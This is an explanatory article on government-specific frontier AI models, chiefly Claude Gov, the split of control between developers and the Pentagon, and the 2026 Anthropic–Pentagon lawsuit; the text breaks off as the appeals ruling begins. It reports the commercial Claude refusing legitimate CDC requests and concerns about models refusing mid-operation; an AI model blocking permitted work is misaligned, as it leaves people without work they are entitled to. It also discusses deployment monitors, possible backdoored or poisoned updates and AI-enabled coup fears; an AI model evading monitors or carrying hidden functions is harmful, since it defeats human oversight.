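# Frontier AI models for national security agencies and the concentration of control

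## What a government-specific model is and who can control it

A government-specific model is a version of an artificial intelligence (AI) model that its developer has trained, adjusted or licensed for government users on terms the public does not get. These models are supplied by frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the United States the main customer is the Department of Defense, or the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon reached agreements with all four companies (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The Intercept (2026) obtained redacted copies of the contracts, which were each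 worth up to $200 million and covered prototypes for purposes from logistics to "warfighting". Those prototypes became the basis of the tools now running on the Pentagon's classified networks.

Much of what outsiders know about how such a model works inside the military comes from a lawsuit. In February 2026 the administration barred Anthropic from federal work after the company refused to drop two limits on how the military could use Claude, and Anthropic sued. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed technical facts. The public evidence about other suppliers is weaker because it consists mostly of the companies' own descriptions and some heavily redacted paperwork.

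### The model and its limits

A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run it. Running a model does not alter it. The District Court found that a deployed Claude model cannot degrade or change on its own, and that Anthropic cannot update it like conventional software. The company has to train a new model and replace the old one.

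Developers limit how a model is used through technical safeguards and a usage policy. The safeguards are training that leads the model to refuse some requests and separate programs that detect or block certain uses while it runs. The usage policy is a set of contract terms on what the customer may not do, and it is effective only if someone can notice a breach. The public version of Claude has all of these limits, but Claude Gov, the version Anthropic makes for national security agencies, keeps only some. Its monitor gives prompts a risk score but cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot read the scores.

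### Classified networks and approval levels

A classified deployment runs a model on a network that the government has approved for secret information. An air-gapped network has no connection to outside networks, so a supplier cannot reach a system on it remotely. But a supplier can still have remote access to a classified network that is not air-gapped. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI describes its classified deployment as a cloud service whose safeguards the company runs and updates.

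Before an agency puts data into a commercial cloud service, officials must approve the service for data of that sensitivity. FedRAMP, a government-wide programme, covers unclassified data, and its *Important Considerations* describes the programme's levels. The Pentagon adds a scale of Impact Levels, which its Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) defines in the *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

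| Approval level | Information it covers |
|---|---|
| FedRAMP High | The government's most sensitive unclassified data, for instance in law enforcement, health and financial systems |
| Impact Level 4 | Unclassified information that law or policy requires agencies to protect, including data that directly supports military operations |
| Impact Level 5 | Similar information that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems |
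| Impact Level 6 | Classified information up to Secret, on infrastructure separate from the provider's other services |
| Top Secret | Information above Secret, which falls outside DISA's guide and under other Pentagon policies |

Users normally reach Impact Level 6 services through SIPRNet, the military's network for Secret communications. Pentagon announcements also refer to an Impact Level 7, which DISA does not define in the guide; SiliconANGLE (2026) describes both levels as environments that can store classified information. FedRAMP High becomes "Class D" under new rules, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). FedScoop reports that the rules become mandatory on 1 January 2027.

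Claude received approval for FedRAMP High and Impact Levels 4 and 5 in June 2025. The same month, a person familiar with the product said Claude Gov could operate in Top Secret environments, according to Washington Technology's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*. These approvals concern data protection and do not determine what an agency may do with a model or how readily the model refuses requests.

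### Three kinds of privilege

Agencies can get three different things that the public does not, sometimes from the same supplier.

One kind of government-specific model behaves differently from the commercial version. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) that its Claude Gov models "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and better understand intelligence and defence documents. An agency might want this because the commercial version can refuse its staff's requests. In 2025, the ordinary commercial Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners arranged a remedy.

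Another kind is an ordinary model on a secret network. Its advantage is that it can work on secret reports, which nobody may paste into a public chatbot. DISA expects the infrastructure at Impact Level 6 to be an exact or close copy of what the provider sells commercially. By OpenAI's account, its classified deployment is of this kind, because the company denies supplying models with their "guardrails off" or without safety training. Models also reach classified networks inside other firms' software. Anthropic wrote in July 2025 that the data company Palantir had built Claude into "mission workflows on classified networks".

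The remaining kind is early access, which means using a model before, or instead of, its public release. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deploy a new model, Mythos, for defensive cybersecurity work. It had briefed senior officials before letting anyone outside the company use the model. The District Court cites news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, and the space agency NASA were deploying it around that time. This advantage lasts only until rivals or the public get something as good, but even a short lead can matter in cybersecurity.

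A government-specific product can also be worse than the public one. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites an official with access to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for AI on unclassified systems. The official said they could get as much done in 20 minutes with a personal Claude subscription at home as in four hours on government systems. The portal had no programming interface and did not work inside the official's inbox.

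### Six levers of control

Control over a model divides into at least six powers: holding the weights, shaping its behaviour in training, setting permitted uses, giving it tasks, seeing the logs, and cutting off access.

Whoever holds a model's weights controls who can run it. Once Anthropic provides a model to the Pentagon or a main contractor for military use, its part in the deployment ends, and it cannot access, alter or shut down that copy. OpenAI has kept its models in the cloud. It says it does not put them on "edge devices" (hardware in the field, such as a drone), where its own safeguards might not apply.

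The developer shapes a model's behavior through training before any user sees it, but the customer can ask for a particular result. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), The Intercept published a contract document that called for OpenAI "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI and the Pentagon both say that the document was a draft and that the signed contract doesn't contain this phrase. A government lawyer had confirmed that it was the signed version but later withdrew the confirmation. The document is good evidence that the Pentagon wanted models that rarely refuse, but it doesn't reliably show what the Pentagon received.

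Contracts set the permitted uses of a model. Anthropic's terms for the military ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 the Secretary of Defense, Pete Hegseth, ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services include an "any lawful use" clause. This clause shifts control over permitted uses from the supplier to the people in government who interpret the law and to whoever can change that law.

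Giving the model tasks is the most widely shared power and the hardest to measure. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), citing the Pentagon's own figures, said more than 1.3 million of its employees had used AI tools over five months. Most of them are users, who type a question and read the answer. Directing a model means deciding which tasks it gets and under what limits, and this matters more when the model works as an agent. When Claude has access to tools, it can carry out tasks without continuous instructions, so a single order may start work that many people would otherwise have handled.

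Logs record what people asked and what the model did. Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, so it has no direct way to learn whether the Pentagon follows the usage policy. OpenAI says its arrangement lets it "independently verify" that the military has not crossed the company's limits, because it runs its own detection programs and has security-cleared staff involved. No outsider has been able to check how well that works on a classified network.

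Either the supplier or the government may try to end the use of a model. Anthropic cannot withdraw a model once it has handed over a copy. OpenAI says it could terminate its contract if the government broke the terms. On 27 February 2026, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles the federal workforce, blocked Claude at once, but the Pentagon's classified systems took much longer. Vincent reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, estimated on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers. An order to stop can take effect slowly where a model is built deeply into other software.

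### Why the levers end up in different hands

The six powers have different sources, so one party need not hold them all. The developer trains the model, negotiation settles its permitted uses, the system's setup determines who holds the weights and logs, and the chain of command assigns tasks. With Claude Gov, Anthropic shaped the model and had a say over its uses, while the agencies and their contractors ran it, gave it work and held the logs. OpenAI conceded "all lawful purposes", with some conditions, but says it kept control of the safeguards that operate while the model runs. Both companies had started from 2025 agreements with the same maximum value.

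Some forms of control are of little use without others. A supplier that sets permitted uses but cannot see the logs has to rely on the customer to report how it uses the model. A customer that holds the weights but cannot retrain the model has to accept its refusals or ask the developer for a new version. The Pentagon has its own check on new versions, because it and its cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations, and Anthropic does not supervise those tests.

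Market share tells us very little about who controls a model. Michael said that before the dispute the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", meaning Claude. On that account Anthropic had the whole market, yet it could neither read prompts nor stop the model. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies for its classified networks, which makes it less dependent on any one of them. Suppliers also have less power to insist on limits, because the Pentagon can turn to another company. Warren suspects that the Pentagon was using the other negotiations to put pressure on Anthropic. Even with eight suppliers, the same few officials could still choose the tasks. The contracts might show whether they do, but Warren wrote in July that the Pentagon had given Congress no details beyond the permission for "lawful operational use".

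People disagree about whether these arrangements concentrate too much power, and in whose hands. Some fear that a few officials could use AI to do what once required many willing staff, any of whom might have refused or spoken out. Theories of AI-enabled coups start from this concern. Others hold that an elected government should decide how its armed forces use a tool, and that a company with a veto would be less accountable than the government.

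### Timeline

Two of the court rulings below reached opposite outcomes on the Pentagon's declaration that Anthropic is a supply chain risk, a formal finding that excludes a supplier from certain government systems on security grounds. According to Michael, the Pentagon made this designation under two different laws, and each has its own court case. The August ruling struck down one designation. When Vincent reported his remarks, Michael was still waiting for an appeals court to rule on the other. The appeals ruling that Reuters covered in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) came two weeks later. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) is the source for the 31 August entry.

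- 2024: US intelligence and defence agencies begin using Claude.
- March 2025: The Pentagon starts using Claude Gov, which Anthropic announces publicly in June.
- July 2025: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI sign Pentagon agreements worth up to $200 million each.
- 9 January 2026: Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause into the Pentagon's AI contracts.
- 27 February 2026: Trump orders agencies to drop Anthropic; OpenAI signs an agreement for classified networks.
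- 7 April 2026: Anthropic announces the restricted release of Mythos, and some agencies soon gain access.
- 1 May 2026: The Pentagon announces agreements with eight companies for classified networks.
- 27 August 2026: A federal district court in California rules for Anthropic on most of its claims.
- 31 August 2026: ChatGPT and Grok join Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil.
- 25 September 2026: Reuters reports that a federal appeals court has upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic.

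## Claude Gov, a model handed over to the agencies

Claude Gov is the best-documented government-specific model, because Anthropic's executives described it under oath when the company sued the government. Anthropic trains the model and hands over a finished copy, which runs on systems the company cannot access. After that, Anthropic can limit how an agency uses it only through the model's trained behaviour and the terms of a contract.

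### How Claude reached the agencies

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in November 2024 through a partnership with Palantir, according to the March 2026 *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Amazon's cloud business was the third partner, and Claude ran on a Palantir platform approved for information up to Secret. Scientific American reported that, by public accounts, Claude was the first large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) to operate inside classified systems.

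That first version preceded Claude Gov. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules*, a commentary on the lawsuit, summarises the history given in a sworn declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic employees with security clearances fine-tuned Claude Sonnet, a commercial model, training it further on a narrower set of examples to suit the classified environment. Anthropic later built Claude Gov on its own initiative and at its own expense, so the design choices were the company's, although it says it worked from customers' feedback.

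The Pentagon started using Claude Gov in March 2025, again through partners' platforms. The model could analyse Top Secret documents. Anthropic also needed permission to support classified projects, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which vets contractors, gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month review. Anthropic's limits on military use were already in force at the time, which the District Court took as a sign that the Pentagon had not regarded the limits as a security risk.

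When Anthropic announced Claude Gov in June 2025, it said that only people working in classified environments could use the models. In July the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office made a two-year agreement with Anthropic. In August Anthropic and the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, announced a deal to deliver Claude Gov to civilian executive agencies, Congress and the federal courts, a much broader group than the users Anthropic had described in June.

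By the time of the lawsuit, the Pentagon depended heavily on Claude. Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) called it "reportedly" the only frontier model on the department's classified systems. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that the Pentagon's uses included intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. Both accounts come from the supplier, but Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" that same month, three days before he moved to exclude the company. In September, Vincent reported that the Pentagon expected to have moved all its classified work to other suppliers' models by October.

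### What differs from the commercial model

For its national security customers Anthropic changed the model's training, the programs that watch it while it runs, and the usage policy.

The commercial model may refuse to work with classified material, which makes sense for the public because someone who pastes a secret cable into a chatbot probably should not have it. But analysts whose job is to read such cables need a model that will work with them, so Anthropic trained Claude Gov to refuse less in these cases. The company also says Claude Gov is better with the languages and dialects that matter to national security, and better at interpreting cybersecurity data. Its announcement contains no measurements, so outsiders cannot tell how large these differences are. Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models.

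The safeguards that operate while the model runs are much more limited. The commercial version's programs can sometimes intervene when they detect harmful activity, but Claude Gov's monitor only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot read. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), from the second of its two court cases, adds that the company cannot operate or access any monitoring system on a deployed model. The scores could still help an official investigate misuse if someone on the government side keeps and reviews them.

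A government addendum to the usage policy removes some of the commercial restrictions. As of January 2026, the policy allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and certain kinds of intelligence collection. It banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare (the use of fully autonomous weapons that kill) from the start, and Anthropic later refused to drop those bans. Anthropic says it has never offered any customer a model without a usage policy.

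The Pentagon's platform partners agreed to this policy, so on those platforms the promise to Anthropic came from a contractor rather than from the military users. The District Court called the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

The two prohibitions would be hard to enforce through training instead. A model receives the prompt and any attached files. A request to pick out names from a batch of messages looks much the same whether the messages belong to one suspect under a warrant or to everyone in a city. Telling the two apart takes information about the wider programme, which the model usually lacks but the people who sign a contract can be expected to have.

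### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The commercial model refused requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. These refusals suggest how a model's general limits can block legitimate government work. Anthropic learned of the problem only afterwards.

Disease control is a likely place for such a clash. An epidemiologist and someone planning harm can ask the same question about how a pathogen spreads, and a developer that sells to the public has to account for both.

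The repair may have taken some time. Ramasamy said that Anthropic worked promptly once it knew of the problem, but Anthropic was still describing the issue as "now almost resolved" in an email exchange with the Pentagon that began on 4 December 2025. *Anthropic vs DoW 6 The Court Rules* describes the remedy as access to a version with fewer guardrails.

Government lawyers brought up the incident repeatedly in the lawsuit, but the District Court found nothing to suggest that the CDC thought the limits malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with the solution. The incident is also weak evidence of how often Claude Gov refuses, because Anthropic had adjusted that model to avoid such problems. The commercial product has both trained refusals and programs that can intervene, and either could have stopped a given prompt. Still, the limits hampered the CDC's work without anyone at Anthropic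 deciding to obstruct it. The company had set its rules in advance for different users, and the agency needed the company's help to get past them.

### From Anthropic to a classified network

The court record allows a fairly complete reconstruction of how a Claude model gets into military use.

1. Anthropic trains a version and provides it to the Pentagon or to a main defence contractor. A separate cloud company hosts it.
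2. The cloud company and the Pentagon carry out security tests and evaluate how the model behaves. Testers give it prompts that imitate real tasks, then compare its answers with model baselines and with human responses.
3. Anthropic responds to feedback and requests during this stage, but it neither runs nor supervises the evaluation.
4. Once the model passes, officials approve it for operational use. The deployed copy is static, so its weights stay as they were on delivery.
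5. If the customer wants different behaviour, Anthropic trains a new version, and that version goes through the same checks. The old one stays in service until the customer confirms that its replacement performs as expected.

Ramasamy compared this to ordering a cake in a restaurant. Once it is served, neither the guest nor the kitchen can alter it, and correcting even a small mistake in the ingredients means baking another one. The comparison fits the supplier well but the customer less well, because anyone with full access to a model's weights and enough skill can retrain them. In Ramasamy's account, though, Anthropic prepares every new version.

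The protection the tests give depends partly on who runs them. Amazon has been a partner since 2024, and Anthropic's court filing lists Amazon's cloud business as one of two companies that hold at least a tenth of Anthropic's stock. The Pentagon's own evaluation is therefore the more independent check. As in any test of this kind, though, evaluators can try only a sample of the prompts that users will later write, and they may miss behaviour that appears only in rare circumstances.

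The arrangement also has a drawback for the military. Anthropic cannot quietly change the model overnight, so it cannot fix a fault that quickly either. Even a small adjustment to what the model refuses requires a new version and another round of testing. OpenAI avoids that delay by continuing to run and update its own safeguards, but this gives the company a lasting presence in the system.

### The evidence that there is no kill switch

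A central concern in the Pentagon's original case for excluding Claude was that Anthropic could interfere with it during a military operation. In a four-page memorandum dated 2 March 2026, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that the company might disable the model or alter its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He also raised the possibility of hidden "backdoors" and of "drift", meaning that Claude could get worse as Anthropic introduced new data.

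Anthropic denied that any of this was possible. Its appeal brief says that it has "no back door or remote kill switch" for a model inside a secure government system, that its staff cannot log in to change or disable one, and that it cannot push an undisclosed update. The company also said that a static model cannot drift because it does not change.

The government's position then changed. In a declaration on 17 March, Michael called it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off the military's use of Claude before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates. By the summer, government lawyers were writing that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern" and arguing instead that Anthropic might deliver a new version it had deliberately "poisoned".

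In August the District Court described Anthropic's evidence on access as unrebutted. Most of that evidence is Ramasamy's declaration, in which he states that Anthropic cannot see prompts, read the risk scores, or alter or shut down a deployed model. He also describes how the Pentagon tests new versions. The description of the usage policy comes largely from Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder. Both men work for Anthropic, whose case they were supporting. No one had cross-examined Anthropic's witnesses when the court first ruled in March, as Michael pointed out in reply to the commentator who summarised their statements.

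"Unrebutted" also describes only the California case. In the parallel case in Washington, D.C., Michael submitted a further declaration listing ways Anthropic could affect its models before and after delivery. One point concerned Anthropic engineers with security clearances. The company replied that only the Pentagon could give such engineers access, and that they would work under its direction and oversight. That answer is reasonable, but it narrows the claim. Anthropic's staff may sometimes work on a deployed model, but they cannot access it without the Pentagon's permission.

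Still, there is good reason to believe the core of Ramasamy's account. The Pentagon and its contractors run the networks, so they were well placed to find a remote connection if one existed, and they had a strong incentive to show it to the judge. The administrative record does not describe one, even in outline. Government lawyers also relied on Ramasamy's description of the testing when it supported their argument. The judge said that his declaration added clarity but that she did not need it to reach her conclusion.

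The worry that Anthropic could sabotage an update is harder to dismiss on technical grounds, because Anthropic controls what goes into each new version and testing might miss something. The District Court accepted that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update without detection. But it objected that this risk was not specific to Anthropic, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Anthropic also argued that a company that wanted to sabotage the military would have accepted the Pentagon's contract terms and stayed in the supply chain.

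A model can also fail its users by refusing requests, without any sabotage or kill switch. The appeals court in Washington gave weight to this danger when it upheld the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail, according to Reuters' *Appeals court declines to block Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

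That sentence would conflict with the California evidence if it meant that Anthropic could switch Claude off, but it may refer to trained refusals, which can happen, as staff at the CDC discovered. Refusals also have greater consequences when a model is working as an agent. A refused question delays an analyst by a few minutes, but an agent that stops halfway through a task may leave others waiting for unfinished work. The Pentagon's tests exist partly to catch such behaviour before the model goes into use, and a model trained to refuse less should show it less often.

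### Who held each power

The company and the government split the six powers over Claude Gov, and the evidence for this is stronger for some powers than for others.

| Power | Who held it | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | The Pentagon or its contractors held the deployed copy | Ramasamy's declaration, undisputed in California |
| Shaping behaviour in training | Anthropic, separately for each version | Accepted by both sides |
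| Setting permitted uses | Anthropic and its customers, by contract | Anthropic's declarations and its emails with the Pentagon |
| Giving the model tasks | The agencies and their contractors | Accepted by both sides |
| Seeing the logs | The government side; Anthropic saw neither prompts nor risk scores | Ramasamy's declaration |
| Cutting off access | The government at any time; Anthropic could only withhold later versions | Ramasamy's declaration, contested by Michael in the Washington case |

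Anthropic therefore had no technical influence after delivery beyond what training had already fixed in the weights. The company stated in its appeal brief that it can influence the Pentagon's use of its models "only prior to operational deployment". A model trained to refuse certain requests can still refuse them on any network, however secret, whether or not anyone at Anthropic knows what the user is doing. But the company cannot aim these refusals at a particular operation or tell afterwards whether the model ever refused.

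The contract, by contrast, can name exactly the uses that worry Anthropic, but the company would have to learn of a breach from partners or the press. One of the Pentagon's complaints was that an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in a particular operation while talking to a software vendor. This is the only known time someone at Anthropic questioned a military use, and it went no further than that conversation. Michael did not cite any step the company took to stop Claude's use in the operation, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon before the exclusion that the company had no objection to that use.

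Anthropic's main leverage was therefore the next version. When Hegseth ordered the exclusion in February 2026, he also required the company to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and President Trump threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the changeover. The copies already on classified networks would have kept running without Anthropic, but the Pentagon stood to lose the help of the company's engineers and any newer model. Because developers replace their best models so often, that loss grows every month, but it could not have stopped an operation already under way.

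## The dispute over permitted uses between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic could explicitly prohibit military uses only in its contract, and in autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to drop those prohibitions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The government then excluded the company, and two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether the exclusion was lawful.

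Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California gives the most detailed account of the talks in her August ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026). Lin ruled for Anthropic and severely criticised the government, but her account of the negotiations rests mainly on the two sides' emails and on testimony the government did not dispute.

### The negotiations

The talks began over putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and let the department, its contractors and their subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". From 4 December, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael negotiated by email for three months, exchanging draft contract language. The messages stayed courteous, and Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if Claude did not suit it. In mid-January he sent a detailed explanation of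 the limits he wanted. He said they came from what Anthropic knew about its models' failures, not from a wish to second-guess the military.

Michael's complaint that Anthropic wanted a part in military decisions stems from a meeting on 4 December. In a later declaration, he stated that Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. He described this as "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Allowing exceptions was more flexible than a flat ban, but the Pentagon's dislike of the idea is understandable, because a commander who needed an exception in the middle of an attack would have had to wait for a company to respond. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operations.

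On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth made the demand a rule for the whole department. In a memorandum on AI strategy, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. The order formally left Michael little room to accept Anthropic's two bans, but he kept exchanging drafts with Amodei until 4 March.

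The dispute was also becoming public. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democratic governments, and on 12 February he spoke to the New York Times about the same subject. Hegseth said the Pentagon would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars". These statements later mattered in court because Anthropic's retaliation claim depended on whether officials had punished it for speaking or for refusing to sign.

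### The case for the limits and the case against them

Anthropic had a different reason for each ban. It banned the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare because it did not think Claude could do this reliably, and a mistake would have grave consequences. This objection was based on the models of the time, so in principle it might not apply to a more reliable model.

Anthropic's objection to surveillance was mostly about the law, and it grows stronger as models improve. Amodei wrote that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address". For instance, an agency might lawfully hold far more information about ordinary people than its analysts could ever read, and a model could read all of it. A promise to use Claude only for lawful purposes would not prevent this, because it is lawful. Anthropic also warned that Claude might collect more about Americans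 than its user intended. It told the court that dropping limits it considered essential would contradict its founding purpose.

The Pentagon based its case on who is accountable for military decisions. When Hegseth announced the exclusion, he wrote that the commander-in-chief and the American people would determine the future of the armed forces, "not unelected tech executives". Michael argued that terms stricter than the law gave Anthropic "an operational veto". In one of his emails he had asked the company to trust the department and its principle of lawful use. On this view, voters already set limits on the armed forces through legislation, and a supplier that adds its own limits substitutes its judgement for theirs.

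Anthropic accepted part of this. In a public statement on 26 February, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He added that Anthropic had never tried to limit the use of its technology case by case. The two sides still disagreed about whether a supplier may set limits in advance as a condition of sale. Customers can usually avoid such a condition by buying elsewhere, but the Pentagon had no ready substitute for Claude on its classified systems, and a condition of sale can work much like a veto when the customer has no alternative.

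### The ultimatum and the orders of 27 February

On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with the Pentagon, or any other agency.

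Hegseth also said he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private production for national defence, to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. This contradicted the threat of exclusion, since it implied that Claude was too important to lose rather than too dangerous to use. Lin took the contradiction as a sign that officials did not genuinely fear sabotage. A less damning reading is that the Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude without Anthropic's restrictions, and either threat might have made the company give in. Because the government chose exclusion, neither court had to decide whether the Act can force a developer to supply a model on terms it rejects, or to train one that refuses less.

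Amodei answered in his statement of 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline had passed, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also forbade any company that does business with the military to have "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have stopped military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts.

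Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March, using two laws. Congress passed the first, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, in 2010 because it feared attacks through a globalised technology industry. The second is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both laws were little known, and Lawfare, a publication on national security law, knew of only one earlier publicly reported use of these powers, in September 2025.

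On 2 March Michael called Anthropic "an unacceptable national security threat" in the memorandum supporting the designation. He was still negotiating two days later, when he sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." No deal followed, and on 9 March Anthropic sued. It filed in two courts because only the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, can hear challenges under the 2018 law.

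| Measure | Whom it affected | What the courts did |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order, 27 February | All federal agencies | Lin suspended it on 26 March and ruled against it on 27 August |
| Hegseth's order to contractors, 27 February | Every company doing business with the military | Lin suspended it on 26 March and ruled against it on 27 August |
| Designation under section 3252, 3 March | Suppliers to the Pentagon's national security systems | Lin suspended it on 26 March and struck it down on 27 August |
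| Designation under the 2018 law, 3 March | The Pentagon and its contractors | The D.C. Circuit left it in force on 8 April and upheld it on 25 September |

### The removal of Claude

Civilian agencies acted within hours or days. On the day of Trump's order, the General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on USAi, the AI service it runs for federal agencies. State Department staff received instructions "to cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The Treasury had removed the models by the end of the following week, and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the country's nuclear weapons, sent Anthropic stop-work orders.

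The Pentagon needed much longer to remove Anthropic's products. On 5 March its chief information officer gave every part of the department 180 days to remove them from all systems and networks, and extended the ban to defence contractors. That period ended on 1 September. Nine days later, Michael estimated that the move of classified work was about 90% complete.

Anthropic won its first court victory on 26 March, when Lin's order suspended three of the four measures, but the order expressly left the Pentagon free to change suppliers. The fourth measure stayed in force because the D.C. Circuit refused to pause it, in an order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company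 against the danger of courts managing the Pentagon's supply of AI during an active conflict. They agreed, however, to hear the case quickly.

The measures also hurt Anthropic's other business. One partner, whose contract was worth millions of dollars a year, switched from Claude to a competing model for its Food and Drug Administration work. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic to ask how the measures affected them. The company estimated that the measures together would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. These estimates come from a party to the lawsuit. The government replied that Anthropic's revenue had grown in the spring, but Lin gave this little weight because the growth came after she had suspended most of the measures.

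### Judge Lin's ruling

Lin held on 27 August that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. Under the test she applied, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win if it proves that it would have responded the same way without that motive.

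Much of the evidence of motive came from what officials had said and written. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump had called it a "radical left, woke company". Michael's memorandum listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk had grown. The orders also came one day after Amodei's public refusal. At the hearing, Lin asked whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, and the government's lawyer would not answer yes or no.

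Government lawyers argued that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this, partly because the same restrictions had applied for years without anyone at the Pentagon recording a supply chain concern. She also concluded that signing the clause would not have protected the company, since the government claimed that Anthropic could secretly alter a model whatever its contract allowed. That conclusion is open to doubt, because Hegseth had offered in his ultimatum to spare the company if it signed.

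Lin's reading of section 3252 is better supported. Congress defined a supply chain risk there as the danger that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system. She read this as covering hidden attacks, whereas Anthropic had argued openly over contract terms. In her view, a supplier does not become an adversary by asking questions or bargaining stubbornly.

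The Pentagon had also skipped steps meant to limit this power. The law requires the secretary to determine that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available and to tell Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted that there were none, but the record contains no evidence that anyone looked for one, and his six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any. Pentagon rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company, and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the decision.

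Lin also found that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before acting, as the Fifth Amendment requires. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Anthropic lost one major claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin repeated that the Pentagon may choose its own AI supplier and end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means.

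### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and Judge Henderson's dissent

Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They considered only the designation under the 2018 law, so much of the case depended on what Congress meant by a supply chain risk in that law.

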